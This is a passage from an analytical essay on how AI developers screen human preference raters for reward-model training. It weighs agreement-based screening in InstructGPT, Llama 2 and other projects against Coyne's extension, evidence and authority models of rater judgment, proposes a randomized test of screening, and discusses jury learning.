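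People who had passed attention checks were also fairly often inconsistent. In 281 cases, the same person scored two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of those cases the scores differed by more than 30 points. Removing everyone who ever did this would be drastic, since such inconsistency may be normal, and rewriting the questions might help more.

None of this shows that filtering makes a better model. The raters scored how harmful prompts were rather than choosing between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their result shows that a developer should check which way a filter shifts the verdicts before treating it as neutral.

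### The missing experiment

None of these projects tested the effect of screening directly by randomly assigning raters to be screened or not and having both groups judge the same contested pairs.

A developer would advertise for raters as usual and randomly assign the applicants to two groups. Everyone in one group would go on to the work, while in the other only those who passed the screening test would. Both groups would get the same instructions, training and pay, and judge the same pairs of answers in the same weeks. Random assignment would rule out the differences in difficulty, timing and recruitment that make the existing figures hard to interpret.

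The pairs should include contested ones, such as the two replies about fasting, and factual controls, in which one answer contains a plain mistake. If the screened group catches more mistakes than the unscreened group but divides on the contested pairs in much the same way, the test is removing careless raters. If the screened group catches no more mistakes but favours the researchers' side of the contested pairs more often, the test is removing raters who disagree with the researchers. The test quite likely does some of both, and the developer could use this comparison to see how much of each.

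The number of raters needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 69% to 86% on one contested pair, the developer would need about 90 working raters in each group. At the pass rate in the earlier example, the developer would have to test about 145 applicants to fill the screened group. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 per person for about half an hour's work. At that rate, the judging would cost around $4,000, though long answers would take more time. Detecting a shift of only five points would require about 1,300 people in each group, or many contested pairs that depend on the same question.

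The developer should then train a separate reward model on each group's choices, using equal numbers of comparisons, and look at where the two models disagree. Paying the rejected applicants to judge the pairs would also help, because their answers would show directly which judgments the test had excluded.

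## Whose judgment raters are meant to supply

Even after a perfect experiment, whether a developer should keep its screening test would depend on whose judgment it wants raters to supply. Suppose screened raters preferred cautious answers more often than unscreened ones but caught no more mistakes. The developer should be pleased with that result if it wants raters to choose as its researchers would, but it should drop the test if it wants to know what users prefer.

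### The argument for screening by agreement

None of the five projects spells out in full why agreeing with researchers makes somebody a good rater. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The comparisons should reproduce the researchers' judgment.
2. Candidates who agree with the researchers on a test will agree with them on new items.
3. Candidates who disagree are mistaken or careless.
4. So screening for agreement improves the data.

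If a rater's job is to choose as the researchers would (the first premise), any different choice is wrong, however carefully the rater made it, and the argument doesn't need the third premise. The third premise matters when the developer wants something else, such as users' preferences, but still treats disagreement with its researchers as a sign of bad work.

OpenAI's earlier summarization project defined a good summary as one its researchers judged good, so their judgments were the right standard for screening raters. That standard is doubtful for InstructGPT, which OpenAI wanted to follow users' intentions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misjudge what a user wanted, and the researchers who wrote the answer key could make the same mistake. OpenAI could have checked the key by asking some customers to rank answers to their own prompts.

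A screening test partly predicts the quality of a rater's later work, since people who don't read the answers will mostly fail it and would have done poor work. But the BeaverTails raters, who agreed with the researchers on at least 90% of their test, agreed with them on only 60% to 70% of their early work.

Agreement may also fail to last because the candidate had no settled opinion to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. They also examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. When people rated chatbots on two prompts with similar meanings, the scores differed by at least 15 points about a fifth of the time. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, since the chatbots' replies could have differed.

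The third premise is the weakest, because some candidates disagree with the researchers on values and an agreement score can't identify them. Skimming may also explain less of the disagreement than one would expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them, found no link between reading less of a response and higher disagreement among raters.

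Ghafouri and colleagues would handle disagreement according to its cause. They would exclude or give less weight to answers from people who have no real opinion, redesign the question if answers change with its wording, and fix the task or screen the raters if people fail at the task itself. They would train on genuine preferences even when these conflict.

It can be hard to decide whether to keep an unusual rater even after the work is done, and a developer with one short test has much less evidence. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one rater labelling passages for emotion left many of them blank. The researchers could calculate agreement on a filtered set of passages, but filtering also changed which passages they were comparing, so they couldn't separate the effect of the rater from that of the passages.

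The argument therefore holds for a developer that wants its own judgment reproduced and tests candidates on items like those they would rate. For other developers, whether it holds depends on how many of the candidates who fail are careless or confused, which none of the five projects reported.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne addresses the first premise directly by asking what raters' judgments are for, and distinguishes three possibilities.

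Under the extension model, raters are meant to answer as the designers would if they had time to judge every case themselves. A designer who thinks a rater got something wrong therefore has no reason to defer to the rater.

On the evidence model, raters tell designers something the designers don't know, either about the world, such as whether a claim is true, or about people's attitudes, such as whether a community finds a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence are being irrational.

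Under the authority model, a rater's choice counts because of who the rater is. Coyne compares a pool of such raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with them. A single contractor doesn't have this authority. The pool has to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to consent to its authority.

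The request for a five-day fasting plan from a user on insulin raises all of these issues. The danger of the fast is a medical fact, and a doctor's answer is evidence about it. A survey could settle whether most people would find a refusal patronising. But neither a doctor nor a survey can settle whether an adult who has been clearly warned should get the plan anyway. Coyne thinks extension or authority can be appropriate for questions like that, where reasonable people persistently disagree and there is no independent standard.

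The table shows what each model implies for a developer. Its entry on gold labels for factual questions goes slightly further than Coyne does, who treats testing against designers' own labels as a sign of extension.

| What raters supply | Whom to select | Researchers' gold labels | Inter-rater agreement as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Suitable | Suitable |
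| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Suitable if the researchers can verify the answer | Suitable |
| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample, or people who can predict others' views | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

Inter-rater agreement is a poor screening test when raters are asked for their own attitudes, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. If 60% of the public finds a joke offensive, two people drawn at random will agree only 52% of the time. A developer that raised this figure by removing raters would get a worse estimate of public opinion.

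Comprehension checks fit every row, since even a representative has to understand the question. But if one group fails the checks more often, the pool stops being representative, so a developer relying on authority would need to track who failed.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of the population a model will serve. On Coyne's account, this is good advice for a developer that wants authority or evidence about attitudes, but not for one that wants extension, where we should expect the raters to resemble the designers.

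Röttger and colleagues draw a partly overlapping distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation is close to extension, except that it requires the developer to write its belief into guidelines. Descriptive annotation collects evidence about attitudes. Neither includes authority, because a survey of beliefs informs the developer but does not bind it.

### How Coyne classifies the projects

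Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with researchers and partly because Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne presents this sentence as describing the project's aim.

Ouyang and colleagues list four caveats about what had influenced the model. First, raters produced the data. Second, the researchers themselves wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions. Third, customers supplied prompts, and fourth, those customers weren't representative of everyone who uses or is affected by language models. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

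Ouyang and colleagues add that they are not claiming that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences. They also think it is impossible to train one system aligned to everybody's preferences, and suggest that different groups might eventually use different models. So the sentence Coyne quotes is good evidence that OpenAI's preferences shaped InstructGPT, but weak evidence that OpenAI set out to reproduce them. The agreement tests support the classification better, because they measured raters against the researchers' own choices.

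Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. It's less clear what their judgments were evidence of. If the crowdworkers decided what "helpful" meant, there was no separate fact for them to report. If Anthropic wanted evidence about public attitudes, about 30 people selected for interesting conversations were an odd sample. The classification makes most sense if Anthropic thought some answers really are more helpful and that thoughtful people are better at recognising them.

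Coyne also classifies Sparrow as evidence, because raters judged whether replies broke specific rules, which looks like an objective matter. But DeepMind chose the rules. Coyne describes Constitutional AI as a mixture of extension with evidence or authority, because a company writes the principles and a language model applies them. Sparrow's rule judgments seem to be the same kind of mixture, except that people apply the rules. Some of the comparisons that trained Sparrow's preference models also came from GopherCite's raters, whom DeepMind had selected for agreeing with researchers.

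Coyne doesn't classify Llama 2, but it would be a clear case of extension, at least for the people who took Meta's test, because they had to match its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions to pass.

### Does the question about cultural groups defeat itself?

Coyne argues that some procedures mix the models in ways that defeat their own purpose. For example, a developer that wants raters to reflect community standards shouldn't reject candidates for disagreeing with its designers. Coyne finds minor cases of this in InstructGPT and Anthropic's project. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent, although Coyne grants that this may have been necessary in practice.

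For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether candidate raters could flag sensitive content and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Coyne thinks both steps suggest the evidence model and so conflict with a procedure otherwise based on the extension model.

The flagging test doesn't clash with extension at all. OpenAI marked candidates against its researchers' own flags, as it did for rankings.

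The question about cultural groups asks for knowledge that the researchers might not have, but an exception in Coyne's theory seems to cover it. If designers want the language model to follow other people's judgments, they should choose raters who are good at tracking those judgments, and the two models no longer conflict.

OpenAI came close to stating such an aim when it said it wanted raters sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. In its instructions for the final evaluations, it also told raters that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. On this reading, the question is about whose reactions candidates can predict, and it makes sense for OpenAI to ask it.

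This reading makes the agreement tests harder to justify, because they penalise a candidate who knows more than the researchers about what offends people in Bangladesh. But the 75% cutoff was soft, so this probably seldom kept anyone from being hired.

OpenAI also had to use this knowledge after hiring the raters. Someone who recognises insults in Bengali improves the data only if they receive the relevant prompts. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which would have helped. But they don't describe matching prompts to raters by cultural group, and most comparisons had only one rater each. Coyne's charge is therefore wrong about the question itself, but it partly applies to the procedure, which asked about cultural knowledge without testing it or, as far as the paper shows, directing prompts to the people who had it.

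Coyne makes a related complaint about InstructGPT's instructions. Raters had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne thinks they wouldn't know whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. This is a little unfair, because the instructions define each term at length, and raters were to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

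But the instructions mix several standards. To judge whether a response follows the user's intention, raters must predict what someone else wants. The ban on promoting illegal activity is a policy, and the test for borderline cases invites raters to consult their own preferences. A cautious rater might prefer to receive the refusal to plan a fast, even while recognizing that the user wanted the plan. Coyne suspects that this kind of confusion helps explain why raters often disagree.

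### The best case for screening

If a chatbot gives a diabetic a dangerous fasting plan, the company that released it shouldn't be able to blame a few dozen anonymous contractors. Coyne argues that treating raters as an extension of the developer keeps responsibility with the developer, whereas treating them as experts or representatives gives the developer some grounds for not interfering with their judgments. Developers also have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. In one of Coyne's examples, a company is entitled to decide whether its model sounds excited or neutral, because the public has no standing in the matter.

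Users also benefit from a consistent standard. OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one rater each, so without a common standard, the winning answer could depend on which rater received the prompt. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) says that neither encouraging nor discouraging raters' own views is better in general, but that a team designing a content moderation system would choose guidelines that encode one belief.

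Careless work is a problem under all three models. If a third of the people in a representative pool click at random, the pool's ratings don't represent anyone's views very well. An agreement test is an easy way to find some of these raters.

This is a good case for having a standard and checking that raters are careful, but a weaker one for agreement tests. A company can take responsibility for a model trained on a representative sample's choices. Written rules can make raters consistent, and factual control items can catch careless ones. An agreement test is easiest to defend when the developer admits that it wants raters to reproduce its own judgment on a question it is entitled to decide, such as tone.

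### The best case against it

Screening raters for agreement can remove dissent before it is recorded. If 30 of 100 raters prefer the direct answer about fasting, the developer can see that the question is disputed and might follow the majority, consult doctors or let users choose a setting. If most people who prefer that answer have failed the test, the question looks nearly settled and the developer has no reason to consider these options. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording which raters disagree, about which items and how confidently, before anyone chooses what the model should do about the disagreement, but a developer can't record this for candidates it has turned away.

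*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and claims that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or labels. That claim is too strong, because detailed guidelines produced very high agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment without anyone being dismissed. The criticism is fair when a developer raises agreement by choosing raters who already think alike.

Discarding dissenting ratings may also make a model worse by the developer's own standards. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters during training. Keeping every rating reduced the model's toxicity about one and a half times as much as majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. The experiment varied how ratings were combined, not how raters were selected.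 Requiring consensus leaves fewer items to train on, which could explain part of its weaker result.

Admitting dissenters doesn't guarantee that they will affect the model, because an ordinary reward model still reduces everyone's choices to one score. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that efforts to include diverse views can still turn several acceptable answers into a single target. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research suggesting that majority votes may be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority of the raters. Screening can shrink that minority, but a developer that stopped screening would still have to change how it combines votes.

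There is also a risk that developers will describe the result as human preference. In their discussion, Ouyang and colleagues reject any claim to have captured broader human values, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the reward model predicts the "human-preferred output". Readers who saw only that phrase wouldn't know that the humans were about 40 contractors, hired partly because they agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

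Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it used them. This could let a company appear to hand decisions, and some of the responsibility for them, to experts or the public while keeping control through how it selects and instructs raters. OpenAI largely avoids this criticism because its researchers openly acknowledged their own influence. The criticism would apply more strongly to a company that used the same procedure but advertised its model as "aligned with human values."

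### Choosing a jury afterwards

Some researchers would collect ratings first and decide afterwards whose judgment to use. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 107,620 social-media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury's makeup, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating and returns the median jury's verdict.

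Information about individual raters improved predictions of their ratings more than information about their groups did. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individuals as well reduced it to 0.61. A developer therefore can't preserve the range of opinion just by hiring one or two people from each group.

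Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and the juries reversed a standard classifier's decision on about 14% of comments. The original raters had also disagreed more about the reversed comments. However, the jury model predicted average ratings better than the standard classifier when both used the same mix of people, so some of the reversals may be due to better prediction rather than the choice of jurors.

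The method depends heavily on who was in the pool. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the requested juror descriptions because the dataset contained too few matching people. That shortage was visible. But if a screening test had already removed dissenters, a developer could ask for six young women and get six who had all agreed with the researchers. The jury would look diverse, and the software would not show that other young women had failed the test.

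Coyne cites jury learning as an example of the authority model, but it fits awkwardly because the developer picks the jury, whereas Coyne's account of authority requires a random or representative one. Gordon and colleagues point out that in American courts the parties argue over who sits on the jury. They suggest that companies publish the composition of their juries so that people affected by the decisions can object. They also warn that companies could use a jury to escape blame, and insist that whoever deploys the classifier remains responsible for it.

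Developers could adapt the idea to comparisons between answers if they recorded which rater made each choice. The 40 or so contractors who helped train OpenAI's InstructGPT each judged enough answers to make their individual choices fairly predictable. But any jury drawn from them would include only people who had done well on OpenAI's tests.
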